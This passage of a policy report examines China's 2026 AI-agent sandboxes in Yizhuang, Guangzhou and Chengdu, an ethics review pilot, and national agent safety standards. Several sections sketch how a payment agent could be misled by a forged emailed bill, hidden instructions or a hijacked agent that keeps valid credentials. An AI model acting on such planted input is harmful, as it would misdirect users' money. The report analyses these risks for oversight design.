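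Factories also pose a difficulty because production lines may need a reliable response within milliseconds, while a language model's answers vary in timing and content. CAICT and 360 point out that an agent's unexplained suggestions are hard to fit into existing control systems and could make those systems unstable.

### What the programs count

Most of these programs measure adoption with numbers and describe safety in words, if they mention it at all.

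| Program | What it pays for or counts | Safety provisions in the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang draft | Installations, purchases, code and demonstration projects | No condition on agents; public data must be anonymized |
| Wuxi draft | Free installation, computing, purchases and technical breakthroughs | Limited permissions, blocked folders, attack drills and a compatibility certificate |
| Changshu draft | Free installation, training and factory projects | Subsidized security certification for skills |
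| Chongqing plan | Over 90 percent adoption by 2030 | Two binding targets for content; limits on agents still to be explored |
| Robot training form | Accuracy, speed, success rate and number deployed | No field for injuries, incidents or emergency stops |
| Bank and city cases from CAICT and 360 | Processing time, staff workload and satisfaction | Detailed recommendations, but no incident figures for either case |

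Published plans show what officials asked for, but actual practice may be stricter or looser. A company with a Longgang voucher may run its agent in strict isolation because its bank or insurer requires it. A cloud platform in Wuxi could promise limited permissions without an inspector ever checking. Adoption figures may also be a poor measure of use, since a district that counts installed agents would include those that people tried once and abandoned.

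Grant records would be more informative. Longgang's draft bases several payments on a company's actual spending, so officials would presumably have to check invoices before paying. At the same time, they could ask how many tasks the agent completed and how many of its actions someone had to reverse. A company that keeps its logs for six months, as AIIA recommends, could easily supply both numbers.

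## Local AI sandboxes and the ethics review pilot

Most of the local programs of 2026 pay companies to build or use agents, but a few test ways to supervise AI. Yizhuang, a development zone in southeast Beijing, checks robots and digital performers before they appear in commercial shows, monitors them during a trial, and then decides whether to license them. Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, admits one-person companies to its sandbox automatically and mostly leaves them alone for a year. Chengdu, in the southwest, has issued a city rule that promotes AI and makes tolerant supervision a general principle.

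### Yizhuang's robots on stage

Officials normally approve a product or business by checking it against existing standards, which didn't work for robots that dance or tell jokes. Zhu Dehang, co-founder of a robot company, told Beijing News that firms had no clear route to approval and were unsure about content review, performing qualifications and venue management (*首个具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地*, 2026).

In June 2026 the zone issued a trial plan for "sandbox approval," a regulatory sandbox with limits on place, time and number of users, as Beijing Youth Daily's *数字艺人获颁“沙盒审批”证明* (2026) explains. The procedure has five steps:

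1. The company applies and submits a plan for the trial.
2. Officials review its credit record, intellectual property, technical stability and ability to control risks.
3. The company runs the trial.
4. Officials supervise and inspect it throughout.
5. If the product passes a final check, the company can get an ordinary business licence.

For performances, the content must also pass a safety review, dedicated safety officers must attend, and the company must keep data and report to officials in real time, according to Science and Technology Daily's *北京经开区“沙盒审批”助力新兴产业合规发展* (2026).

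Yuri, an AI virtual idol with more than a million followers, was the first performer to enter, on June 11. A review panel examined who owned the rights to the character, whether the language model's content was safe, and how the company would run performances online and at venues, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026).

Three companies with performing robots then received entry certificates on August 20. One makes a humanoid that dances and interacts with spectators, another has a four-robot band that plays real instruments, and the third uses robots made by Unitree for formation dancing. The zone registered seven robots and 14 safety officers and connected 16 remote cameras, according to the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *全国首个具身机器人演出“沙盒审批”试点落地北京经开区* (2026).

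Officials can monitor each robot's location, its operating data and video from the venue, and the system alerts them to anything abnormal. An electronic fence keeps the robots within the performance area. A register links every robot to a company and a named safety officer, so investigators will know whom to question after an accident. Wuxi similarly linked every stretch of river to a named official.

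None of these performers is clearly an AI agent in the full sense. The dancing robots have a set of more than 20 custom moves, so people have probably decided most of what they do in advance. A company team operates Yuri, a digital character. The humanoid that interacts with spectators comes closest, but it can respond to someone in the front row without planning a task or using anyone's accounts. The trial could produce a good procedure for supervising agents, but its accident rate would be weak evidence about the safety of software that pays bills. For a payment agent, the nearest equivalent of the electronic fence would be a spending limit that its bank enforces.

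Supervision is also unusually heavy. Yizhuang has two registered safety officers for every robot, while Jiangmen requires one remote officer for every three driverless vehicles. Yizhuang plans to extend the method to factories, shops, public services and government work, where companies are unlikely to pay for that many officers. A robot that performs safely with two officers might do worse when one officer watches twenty machines, so the final check should be done with the staffing the company plans to have afterwards.

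Even a year without serious accidents would leave a lot of uncertainty. If each of the three companies staged two shows a week, they would complete 312 in a year, and the upper bound on the serious accident rate would still be about 1 percent per show, nearly the same as for the 300 clean payments in the earlier example. As with robotaxis, minor falls, fence alerts and interventions by safety officers would provide useful evidence sooner.

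Officials already collect the information they need to count these events. The zone's August announcement reports how many machines and people entered but gives no figures for refusals, accidents or completed exits. The robots had only just been admitted, so it was too early to expect exits. Figures on refusals would be useful even now, because applicants have more reason to prepare if the review turns some of them away. One participating company told the zone that it did not see entry as relaxing supervision and expected to take on fuller responsibility for safety.

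### Guangzhou's automatic entry

In March 2026, Guangdong issued China's first provincial plan to promote one-person companies, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *在南沙，“轻”是一种力量* (2026). In Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, a founder can register a company in as little as half a day and get vouchers for computing power.

The city's sandbox adds almost no paperwork. *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (2026), a commentary in the leading state newspaper Economic Daily, describes it as "no application needed, automatic entry." A company usually stays for a year, during which officials do not punish a first violation and visit only to follow up a complaint or lead or to carry out a special inspection.

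Many of these companies won't involve AI agents in the full sense. A founder who uses a chatbot to write advertisements poses little danger, and routine inspections would waste her time and the inspector's. But another founder might run an agent that reads and pays customers' invoices. Guangzhou admits the company rather than a particular product, so both founders enter on the same terms. The second founder may also have no colleague to review her code or switch off the agent while she sleeps.

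Relying on complaints works much better for visible errors than for hidden ones. Suppose that an agent makes a wrong payment for each of 200 customers, and each customer has a 5 percent chance of complaining to regulators. The chance that nobody complains is 0.95^200, or less than one in 20,000. Now suppose that the agent instead leaks the data of 200 customers, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of noticing the leak, tracing it to the agent and complaining. The chance that inspectors have no complaint to follow up is then 0.995^200, or about 37 percent.

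Special inspections could fill this gap if Guangzhou aimed them at agents that move money or read private messages. Inspectors could check a sample of an agent's activity logs to see whether it sought approval before paying. They wouldn't need to visit, because they would learn little from looking at a laptop in someone's home.

The promise not to punish first violations comes with conditions, at least for market regulators. In November 2026 SAMR issued a national rule on how these regulators should decide penalties. Wang Enkui's *“首违不罚”不是免罚金牌柔性执法当有法度* (2026) explains that a company can avoid punishment for a first offense only if the harm is minor and the company corrects the problem promptly. Under an earlier national notice, SAMR's *市场监管行政违法行为首违不罚、轻微免罚清单（一）*, officials who waive a penalty should order the company to stop the violation immediately, guide it to compensate customers, and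 supervise any recall that the law requires.

Some leniency is also available outside the sandbox. *关于印发广州市市场监管系统行政执法减免责清单（2025年）的通知* (2025), a notice from Guangzhou's market regulator (广州市市场监督管理局), introduced a list of waived and reduced penalties for the city's whole market regulation system, valid for five years. Automatic entry and the limits on inspection are therefore probably the sandbox's more distinctive concessions.

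Agents make it harder to decide what counts as minor harm. If an agent overpays 10,000 bills by 3 yuan each, no single customer loses much, but the total loss is 30,000 yuan. The company's founder may call this one software error and a first offense. Regulators would need the logs to judge the total, and a company that entered the sandbox automatically may not have kept any.

Data protection rules are also becoming lighter for small companies. Since September 1, 2026, businesses that handle the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people have been able to use simplified procedures, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *中小企业个人信息保护“减负”新规* (2026). This threshold makes sense for a gym or a small online shop, but a single founder's agent could read the email of 90,000 people and remain under it. One of the simplest procedures for notifying customers doesn't cover sensitive information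 or data that the company passes to other firms, so a company whose agent pays bills probably couldn't use it.

An older scheme in Chongqing shows that light supervision can include explicit limits. The Chongqing Administration for Market Regulation's *关于开展“沙盒监管”工作的指导意见* (2024) tells officials to "observe more and intervene less" with new kinds of business, but also to supervise the whole process and maintain minimum safety standards in food, medicine, product quality and hazardous equipment. Guangzhou could keep automatic entry for most companies and set similar limits for agents, such as separate approval for payments above a certain amount.

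### Chengdu's city rule

Chengdu's 36-article measures on promoting the AI industry took effect on September 1, 2026. They call for high-quality development of agents, robots and smart devices, and the final part provides for government regulation, industry self-discipline, companies' own management and public supervision. Economic Daily groups Chengdu with Yizhuang and Guangzhou in its discussion of sandboxes. However, Chengdu's measures set out a general approach to supervision, while the other two places have procedures for particular companies or products.

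Chengdu chose a government rule because officials can amend it more quickly than a regulation passed by the city's legislature. Science and Technology Daily's *全国首个人工智能地方政府规章《成都市促进人工智能产业发展办法》正式实施* (2026) reports this explanation from a local official, who said that the rule would first be tested in practice and that the city can propose turning it into a local regulation after two years. September 2028 would therefore be a natural time to check whether agents had caused harm and to write firmer duties.

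The data officials collect before 2028 will affect the check Chengdu's legislators make that year. The city's separate AI action plan, issued in July, repeats the national adoption targets for smart devices and agents. It also aims for 100 innovative products and 100 demonstration uses, according to 第一财经's *成都：到2027年实现人工智能核心产业规模突破2600亿元 增速超30％* (2026). If officials track only progress toward these targets, legislators will have little evidence on safety.

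Other cities are writing their own laws. Hangzhou published a draft regulation in August 2026 that supports one-person companies and names agents as a priority industry. It also proposes graded safety assessments for open-source AI and rules for using AI in public decisions, according to Huang Jiahuan's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (2026). *AI立法地方探路* (2026), published in Xinhua's weekly magazine Outlook, describes local AI laws as exploratory steps toward later national safety rules. For local laws to serve this purpose, cities would have to record which provisions prevented harm, because national drafters could otherwise compare only the wording.

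### The five questions applied to the three cities

Yizhuang has the strongest design by a wide margin, but it has the least experience with agents that use people's accounts.

| Question | Yizhuang | Guangzhou | Chengdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did organizers require safety measures for entry? | Yes: checks on the company, technology, content and risk controls | No: one-person companies enter automatically | The city rule has no reported entry test for agents |
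| Did anyone measure safety during the trial? | Partly: officials monitor robots, but no accident rates are public | Mainly through complaints, leads and special inspections | The city's headline targets cover adoption, products and industry size |
| Could a supervisor stop it? | Yes: officials can respond to alerts and intervene in a performance | Probably, under ordinary law, if a problem came to officials' attention | Probably, under ordinary law |
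| Did anyone check safety at exit? | The plan requires a final check, but no results are public | The stay usually ends after a year, with no reported safety test | The city may reconsider the rule after two years |
| Did the requirements pass into binding national rules? | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet, though the rule could become a local regulation |

In Yizhuang, as in the central bank's sandbox, applicants had to satisfy a regulator before starting. Yizhuang's officials controlled entry because a commercial show already needed approval. Guangzhou had no similar permit to withhold from a founder selling software, which may explain part of the difference. Their goals also differed, as Yizhuang set out to make an unfamiliar product lawful, while Guangzhou wanted to make it easier to start a business.

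### Should one city's approval count everywhere?

Economic Daily's main complaint is that each city runs its own sandbox. A product that passes in one province may have to enter another sandbox before its maker can offer it elsewhere, even though software can reach the whole country within days. Some provinces have begun to recognize each other's results, but the newspaper argues that separate agreements cannot replace a national system. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments, so an agreement between every pair would require 465 agreements.

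Economic Daily also points out that China has no uniform national rules for isolation and permissions in these trials. CAICT has published a voluntary standard for technical sandboxes, but the newspaper doesn't consider it a substitute for a national one. It proposes common technical standards with minimum security settings; national rules for entry, operation and exit; and nationwide recognition of products that complete a trial.

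Recognizing test results from other cities would spare developers repeated tests and might improve safety in some places. A small city without specialists could rely on a thorough test done in Beijing instead of running a poor one itself.

If cities recognized each other's approvals, developers might look for the easiest sandbox. Suppose ten cities run sandboxes and each correctly refuses an unsafe agent 80 percent of the time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refuse it is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so a developer who applied to all ten would have about an 89 percent chance of getting at least one approval. Recognition would then admit the agent to all ten cities, rather than the two it would enter on average without recognition.

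In practice, cities' decisions would not be fully independent, because they might use the same test and miss the same fault. Repeated approval would then cost more without catching many more faults. But if cities recognized each other's approvals, a careful city would lose the chance to catch what a careless one had missed. In Guangzhou, for example, a company could complete its year because its agent was safe, because nobody used it, or because nobody complained. None of these would justify admitting the agent to a hospital in another province.

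Economic Daily asks for common standards as well as recognition, so its full proposal partly answers this objection. But officials could announce recognition in a short notice, while agreeing on tests would take much longer. The newspaper says companies would feel recognition most directly, so officials may also hear the most demand for it. If they introduced recognition before common standards, the weakest sandbox's requirements could become the effective national standard.

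Common minimum rules would reduce that risk without making every sandbox identical. Before another city accepted an agent, its developer could have to show:

- that the agent stayed within its permissions when outsiders tried to misuse it
- that isolation worked and a supervisor had successfully stopped the agent during a task
- how many tasks it completed, and how many caused harm or needed human correction
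- which software version the sandbox tested, for what use and under how much supervision.

The last item would limit an approval to the conditions tested. A robot that passed on a fenced stage with a safety officer could perform at a similar venue in Shanghai, but its maker would need new evidence before placing it in a nursing home. A city should also keep the power to suspend an approved agent locally, as cities could with robotaxis.

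SAMR already uses a more centralized arrangement for new kinds of hazardous equipment. Under its *特种设备安全沙盒监管实施方案（试行）*, a national technical committee assesses whether a product qualifies and later conducts the technical review. A national recall center follows the trial and organizes the expert assessment when the product leaves the sandbox. Applicants in different provinces therefore face the same reviewers. A national committee could similarly review office agents that make payments or control machines and leave simpler products to the cities, since it could not examine every office agent in China.

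Minimum rules have disadvantages too. Drafters might choose requirements that the largest companies already meet and small companies can't afford, or write them so loosely that every existing sandbox qualifies. Binding standards may also take two or three years, as they did for driver assistance. In the meantime, cities could recognize each other's evidence but make their own decisions. A developer would submit the same test records everywhere, which would avoid much of the duplicate testing.

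Economic Daily's proposed national information platform would help if it included refusals and incidents, because a city could then see whether others had already rejected an agent. A platform that listed only successful sandbox exits would mainly help developers advertise.

### The ethics review pilot

MIIT is running a different supervision trial, in which reviewers consider the ethical risks of an AI project. Ethics review is familiar from medicine, where a committee examines a study before researchers recruit patients. For a payment agent, a committee might ask what data the agent keeps, who will repay a customer after an error, and whether elderly users can understand what they are authorizing.

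The ministry's notice formally launched the pilot shortly before May 9, 2026, when Xinhua reported it in *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (2026). The pilot builds on trial measures for AI ethics review that the ministry and other government bodies had issued. It runs in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, and the first cities include Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Chengdu. This choice of locations looks like another case of positive selection.

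Provinces are to write more detailed review rules, help organizations set up ethics committees, and try out centers that provide reviews as a service. Reviews in the cities cover AI models, their training data, and uses in manufacturing, education, health care, finance and agriculture. Reviewers look for discrimination, emotional dependence, privacy leaks and unclear responsibility when AI causes harm.

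The pilot's fields are defined by where people use AI rather than by how much a system can do by itself. An agent that assesses loans would fall within finance, and one that operates factory machines within manufacturing. A general-purpose agent that answers email and pays household bills fits less neatly, though reviewers could examine the model behind it. The questions about privacy and responsibility apply directly to agents, but the list of risks does not specifically include excessive permissions or hidden instructions, which could make an agent harmful even when its purpose is ethical.

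An ethics committee also can't tell from a project plan whether the finished agent will act on a false electricity bill. It can require the developer to test for this and to make the agent seek approval before each payment, but someone still has to check the results. Ethics review would therefore work best as a condition for entering a sandbox, where a trial can test whether the safeguards work.

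The ministry expects the pilot to turn experience from reviews into technical standards and to establish a national service for monitoring ethical risks. Public accounts give no deadline for either. The planned standards give the pilot a more explicit route to national influence than Guangzhou's sandbox has, although they may be voluntary. On August 26, MIIT said it was organizing reviews in several cities and that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Beijing News' *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). The number of projects that reviewers changed or refused would be better evidence of the pilot's effect on developers than either statement.

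The review centers may be most useful to one-person companies, whose founders cannot form an independent committee. Guangzhou, which is in both programs, could continue to admit ordinary businesses automatically but send a founder to a center before her agent gained access to customers' money. Reviews would have to be quick and cheap, or founders would have a reason to describe their agents as simple chatbots.

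## Agent standards and where their safety clauses come from

MIIT expects its ethics review pilot to lead to technical standards. Accounts of Chinese policymaking usually describe this order, with local trials first and national rules after. Agent standards have mostly not followed it. An industry association published safety requirements for agents in October 2025, five months before Longgang drafted its OpenClaw subsidies. By the end of June 2026, when most of the local programs were only months old, national bodies had released a series of documents on connecting agents and ordered work on a mandatory safety standard.

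### A standard that forbids payments

The early text is a group standard, the China Software Industry Association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), which took effect on October 10, 2025. It applies to agents on phones, computers and wearable devices that work with other companies' apps. Before a user turns on an agent, the agent must explain what it can do and what data it will use, and get the user's consent. It may ask only for the permissions a task needs. It must keep a record of instructions and actions that the user can review, and let the user change, stop or take over what it is doing.

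The standard also prohibits agents from performing operations that affect a user's property or personal safety. An annex gives examples, including payments, transfers, share trading, password changes, accepting agreements and unlocking doors. An agent could order goods or book a taxi if it showed a reminder and let the user stop it, but the user would have to make the payment, so an agent that paid a monthly electricity bill would break the rule.

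Most of the other clauses resemble older rules for phone apps. The standard's only references are two standards on how apps handle personal information and China's two main data laws. Its drafters were universities, a research institute, several software companies and more than 30 regional software associations. The text mentions no trial.

A second group standard, the Zhongguancun smart city alliance's *智能体构建技术要求* (2026), came out on June 12. It takes its definition of building an agent from the Implementation Opinions, issued five weeks earlier. The standard requires a person to confirm any use of a high-risk tool before the agent proceeds. Tools that change files or run system commands must work in an isolated environment. The agent must record the full chain of tools it used, and a user must be able to stop it mid-task or take over.

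Under the June standard, an agent could pay the electricity bill once the user approved the payment. A developer that finds the October ban inconvenient can follow the June standard instead, since both are voluntary.

The June standard's clearest addition is isolation, which the October standard does not require. MIIT's platform had recommended it to OpenClaw users in March. The alliance may have learned from the OpenClaw craze, but engineers had isolated risky software for decades, so its drafters probably already knew to include it. Neither standard requires developers to report incidents to a regulator.

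The June standard may be linked to pilots through its drafters, which include the company that runs Beijing's data exchange and two companies from Xiong'an, one of the sites of the central bank's sandbox. Their staff could have brought lessons from those trials. But the standard's references are to other standards, a glossary of data terms and the Implementation Opinions, not to pilot findings.

Some standards treat safety as one part of an agent's general ability. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's February 2026 draft, *人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法*, grades agents on four levels and scores them in five areas, one of which covers safety and alignment with values and professional knowledge. To reach a level, an agent must score above a baseline of at least 80 out of 100.

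If each area carried 20 points, an agent that scored 1 for safety and full marks in the other four areas would total 81 and pass. The draft partly guards against this, because testers should deduct points for harmful acts such as deleting data and can fail an agent outright for unlawful ones. They should also raise the baseline for agents that need to be especially safe. A separate minimum score for safety would prevent this more simply.

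### Seven parts for connecting agents

On June 26, 2026, SAMR released GB/Z 185-2026, a national standards series on how agents find, identify and work with one another. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the series aims to set up a single identity system for all agents. Its stated purposes include preventing identity fraud and data leaks, according to the 21st Century Business Herald's *工信部：推进AI隐私保护等标准研制* (2026).

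The series also has a commercial purpose. MIIT points out in its explanation, *AI进入“协同时代”！* (2026), that agents from different companies have no common way to identify themselves or describe their abilities, which makes connecting them expensive. Under the ministry's guidance, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) organized more than 70 companies, universities and institutes to write the series.

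Part 1 sets out the overall structure, which separates the user, the agents, the services that manage identities, the services that help agents find each other, and the outside tools and data the agents use. The remaining six parts follow a task from beginning to end. Suppose a woman uses a payment agent to get her bill directly from the electricity company's billing agent.

1. Registration (Parts 2 and 3): each agent goes through an identity registration service. The service verifies the agent, opens an account for it, gives it a code that no other agent has, and issues a credential.
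2. Description (Part 4): the billing agent's entry explains what it can do, in this case supply household electricity bills.
3. Discovery (Part 5): the payment agent searches for an agent with that ability and finds the billing agent.
4. Identity check (Part 3): each agent checks the other's credential. They may start work only if both checks succeed.
5. Interaction (Part 6): the billing agent uses the result of the check to decide what the payment agent may see, and sends this customer's bill.
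6. Tool use (Part 7): the payment agent calls the payment service in a standard format and sends the money.

In such systems, an agent usually proves its identity by signing a fresh random message with a secret key. A criminal who had copied the electricity company's code but not its key would fail the fourth step, so his agent could not pose as the billing agent. If something went wrong later, investigators could use the code to identify the registered agent involved. The registration service can also lock an agent's account, which should make other agents refuse to deal with it.

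The check would not stop the false bill described at the start, because the criminal sent it by email. To stop it, the payment agent would have to ignore emailed bills and accept only those from a registered agent. A hijacked billing agent would also keep its valid credential, so it could send a forged bill that passed every step. A criminal might also register his own agent under a plausible name if the registration service did not check applicants closely.

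An identity check also cannot catch honest mistakes, which can occur even when both agents have perfect credentials. At a conference in September, Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of the payments company Ant Group, warned that even a 2 percent rate of wrong decisions does serious damage as errors build up, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *如何管行为、管关系？* (2026). If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of being wrong, an agent would complete a task of 50 decisions without an error about 36 percent of the time (0.98^50).

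### Guidance ahead of practice

The letter Z in the code marks the series as guidance, so a developer may ignore it, and no law keeps an agent without an identity code off the market. Public descriptions can make the series sound more binding. Fan Kefeng, a vice president of CESI, said that it set basic principles and an entry threshold for agents' abilities, according to Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026).

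The series could still become a norm if large platforms adopted it. If the main payment apps refused to deal with unregistered agents, small developers would need codes even if the law didn't require them. The platforms would then decide how strictly to apply the rule, and whoever runs the registration services would control much of the access to the market.

At a meeting in July, CESI's vice president Liu Xiangang said the institute would next fill gaps in the standards, including those for auditing agents and for transactions between them, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026). An agent that pays bills needs both kinds of standards. The organizers also issued the first nodes of the identity code system at that meeting, so the system began operating before the rules on auditing existed.

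In November, more than four months after the release, Ao Li of CAICT said that links between agents on different companies' platforms were still in technical trials. He thought trials in specific settings should test whether anyone needed such links, how well they worked and what they cost, according to Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). In July, just after the series came out, Han Xia, who helps lead an MIIT advisory committee, had called for early trials. National drafters wrote this standard first, and the trials are supposed to follow, as with the newer standards for data.

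MIIT mentions two international protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting AI models to tools and A2A for connecting agents, but argues that neither has won general agreement or fully meets the industry's needs. Chinese companies were making proposals abroad at the same time. In February 2026, Huawei engineers submitted a draft, *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026), to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. The draft covers registration, discovery, connections across organizations and access control, which are nearly the same stages as in the Chinese series. It is unclear which text influenced the other, or whether both came from the same discussions.

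### The planned mandatory standard

On June 27, 2026, the Standardization Administration, 国家标准委 (2026), ordered work on a mandatory national standard for the basic safety requirements of agent applications (plan 20263116-Q-252). The standard does not exist yet, but it could matter more than any existing document. It is first on a list of 29 mandatory standards that also covers heated tobacco, farm machinery and electric wheelchairs. The CAC is in charge, and TC260 will manage the technical work.

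Three organizations are responsible for drafting.

- China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, also sells computing and AI services.
- CESI organized the series on connecting agents.
- CNCERT is the national cyber emergency center that warned the public about OpenClaw in March.

The standard will apply to agent products and services offered to the public, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), a report in the telecoms industry newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News. It should address information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools, and agents that depart from the user's intent. The drafters are meant to turn general safety limits into technical requirements that a laboratory can test. Regulators could then use these requirements to decide which products may enter the market.

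The Implementation Opinions leave the status of a bill-paying agent unclear, but the standard should cover one that a company offers to the public. It would probably not cover an agent that a bank uses internally to review loan applications. OpenClaw is harder to classify because users can download and install the free program themselves. Tencent's one-click version looks like a product offered to the public, but it is less clear who would have to make a self-installed copy comply.

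The newspaper traces the project to China Mobile's research in four standards organizations: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), TC260, MIIT's committee on AI standards and the China Communications Standards Association. It mentions no local pilot, but this is fairly weak evidence that none contributed, since the newspaper praises China Mobile at length and had little reason to credit a city government. The drafters may also know about local trials that the article leaves out. Still, work in standards bodies is the project's only documented origin.

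China Mobile was developing a way to test agents at about the same time, and four of its employees proposed it to the Internet Engineering Task Force in July 2026. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 55 measures in four groups and includes simulated attacks. A company that helps write both a legal requirement and a test for it may produce a requirement that inspectors can check, but it may also favor risks that its own test measures well.

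The order gives the drafters 18 months, the longest schedule on the list, so the text is due in late December 2027. Companies then normally get time to comply, so the standard will probably not bind them until after the 2027 deadline for the national adoption target.

Members of TC260's working group on AI safety discussed the project's progress on July 18 at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to a Sina post, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). Southern Metropolis Daily reported in September that the standard was still being written. The drafters do not appear to have published a text by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet compare its clauses with a pilot's findings.

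The new national five-year plan for information technology may also help with enforcement. It calls for better assessment and filing of agents, according to Zhao Jingwu (2026) in Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*. If regulators required developers to pass a test based on the mandatory standard before filing an agent, they could check its compliance before it entered the market. Zhao also points out that the technology, the business models and the division of labor between companies have not settled. That is a good reason for the standard to state what an agent must achieve and let developers choose the method.

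### Guides for deployment, isolation and tools

In the meantime, companies have many voluntary texts to choose from. In July 2026 TC260 released a practice guide for businesses on deploying and using agents safely. It is probably the final version, under a broader name, of a draft guide on OpenClaw-type agents that the committee opened for comment on March 31. If so, TC260 responded to the OpenClaw craze within weeks and finished the guide in about four months.

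TC260 has also published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. At the July 18 meeting, the working group voted to prepare six guidance documents on AI safety for public comment, covering finance, health, education, government services, broadcasting and emergency management. The finance document could be useful for payment agents, but it will not be binding either.

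CAICT's voluntary standard for technical sandboxes covers the isolated spaces in which agents run. On June 10, CAICT, Xinhua's website and other organizations released a broader guide to AI assistants. The guide defines five levels of safety, from basic legal compliance to defense against persistent, skilled attackers, according to Xinhuanet's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026). It also requires isolation while an agent carries out actions and human review of dangerous actions. In financial services, a person must review every operation that involves funds, and the provider must be able to trace the whole transaction. Testers would examine documents and settings and carry out simulated attacks.

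These requirements are strict for a voluntary text, but their main weakness is that companies can choose not to apply for a level. The organizers also have an interest in the result. The guide stresses that an assistant should draw on an authoritative source of knowledge, and Xinhuanet's article recommends Xinhua's own news and policy material. That might reduce false answers, but it would do little to stop an assistant from making a wrong payment.

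MIIT is preparing standards for the connections between agents and tools. Its plan for a seventh batch of industry standards in 2026 includes safety requirements for using MCP and basic requirements for agents' interfaces, according to a Sina post, *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026). A developer might use MCP to connect an agent to a company's customer database, and a poorly secured connection could let the agent read every customer's record when it needed only one. Like most industry standards, these would normally be voluntary. Chinese regulators are writing these safety rules for a protocol that the American company Anthropic introduced, which shows how a foreign technology can influence what they choose to regulate.

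### Which came first

The dates below show the main standards alongside the local programs and the warnings about OpenClaw. DigiChina describes the March 2025 standard as mainly about technical and service capabilities, so it is not an early safety rule.

| Date | Type | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2025 | Standard | CAICT and more than 20 companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei, release a standard for agents that develop software |
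| October 10, 2025 | Standard | The software association's safety requirements take effect |
| December 26, 2025 | Standard | The Internet Society of China publishes a group standard on what agents need to be able to do in different uses |
| February 2026 | Draft standard | Shanghai's AI association proposes grades for agents |
| March 7 to mid-March 2026 | Local programs | Six districts draft subsidies for OpenClaw |
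| March 8–11, 2026 | Warnings | MIIT and CNCERT warn of weak settings, data leaks and malicious plug-ins |
| March 31, 2026 | Draft guide | TC260 seeks comments on the use of OpenClaw-type agents |
| May 8, 2026 | National policy | Three central bodies issue the Implementation Opinions |
| June 2026 | Local program | Yizhuang starts its sandbox and admits a virtual performer |
| June 12, 2026 | Standard | The Zhongguancun alliance requires isolation and human confirmation |
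| June 26, 2026 | National guidance | SAMR releases the series on connecting agents |
| June 27, 2026 | National order | Work on the mandatory standard receives formal approval |
| July 2026 | Guide | TC260 releases its deployment guide for businesses |
| July 31, 2026 | Local program | Chongqing plans a sandbox and an emergency cutoff for agents |
| August 20, 2026 | Local program | Yizhuang admits three companies' performing robots |
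| December 2027 | Mandatory standard | The text is due |

The software association published the clauses on consent, limited permissions, logs and user control in 2025, so the local programs of 2026 cannot be their source. From March 2026 onward, standards and local programs developed at the same time. The June order came in the same month that Yizhuang opened its sandbox, far too early for the trial to have produced results.

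The OpenClaw craze is more likely to have influenced national standards than any official pilot. TC260's draft guide followed it within weeks and covered the same type of agent. CNCERT, one of the bodies that issued the March warnings, is now writing the mandatory standard, and its staff would probably draw on what they learned about weak default settings and malicious plug-ins. But they would have learned it from uncontrolled mass use, which is closer to what happened in online lending than to a planned trial.

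Private trials may also have shaped the safety clauses. Zhou Zhifeng, a senior vice president of Ant, told the September conference about a company with 30,000 employees and 100,000 active agents. Engineers at such a company can find out which permissions cause trouble long before a city organizes a pilot. What they learn could then shape a standard through the drafting committee, without any public record of what failed.

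Official pilots could still influence the mandatory standard, since the drafters have until the end of 2027. Yizhuang could send them its records of alerts and interventions, and Chongqing could report whether its emergency cutoff worked in practice. Drafts of mandatory standards normally come with a note explaining the basis for their requirements. If that note cited a city's results, the case that pilots shape safety norms would be much stronger than it is now.

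### What large companies contribute

Large companies and state institutes take part in nearly all of this work, and officials want them to. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, urged government departments, leading companies and research institutes to speed up standards for assessing agents' safety and grading their risks, according to Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026). SAMR and MIIT are coordinating 146 national AI standards projects, by Yicai's count, and could hardly write them all with their own staff.

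These companies know how agents fail and can tell whether a requirement is practical. They can also steer requirements toward products they already sell. In September, Ant announced work on two group standards at the Cyber Security Association of China, one on how agents prove their identity and authority and another on safety while they run. Ant operates Alipay, one of China's main payment apps, so it has good reason to want agent payments secured rather than banned.

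The October 2025 standard prohibits agents from making payments, and its listed drafters include none of the large internet platforms or state telecoms companies. The June 2026 standard permits high-risk actions after confirmation, and a China Unicom institute is the first drafter listed. Two standards are too few to show that the companies caused the difference. It may also have arisen because the June standard covers a broader range of agents and because many businesses by then wanted agents that could finish a task. Requiring confirmation may also be the better rule, since people who find a ban too inconvenient will use an agent that ignores it.

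Neither standard lists a consumer organization among its drafters. Users are most likely to know whether a confirmation screen is clear, and they bear the loss when it is not. CNCERT and CESI should give the mandatory standard some independence from commercial interests, but they represent security and technical expertise rather than users. Even a small choice can matter, as in Shanghai's draft, where a single total score lets good performance make up for poor safety. During the public consultation on the mandatory standard, consumer groups and pilot cities could ask for a separate pass mark for payments, based on how often agents send money without valid approval.

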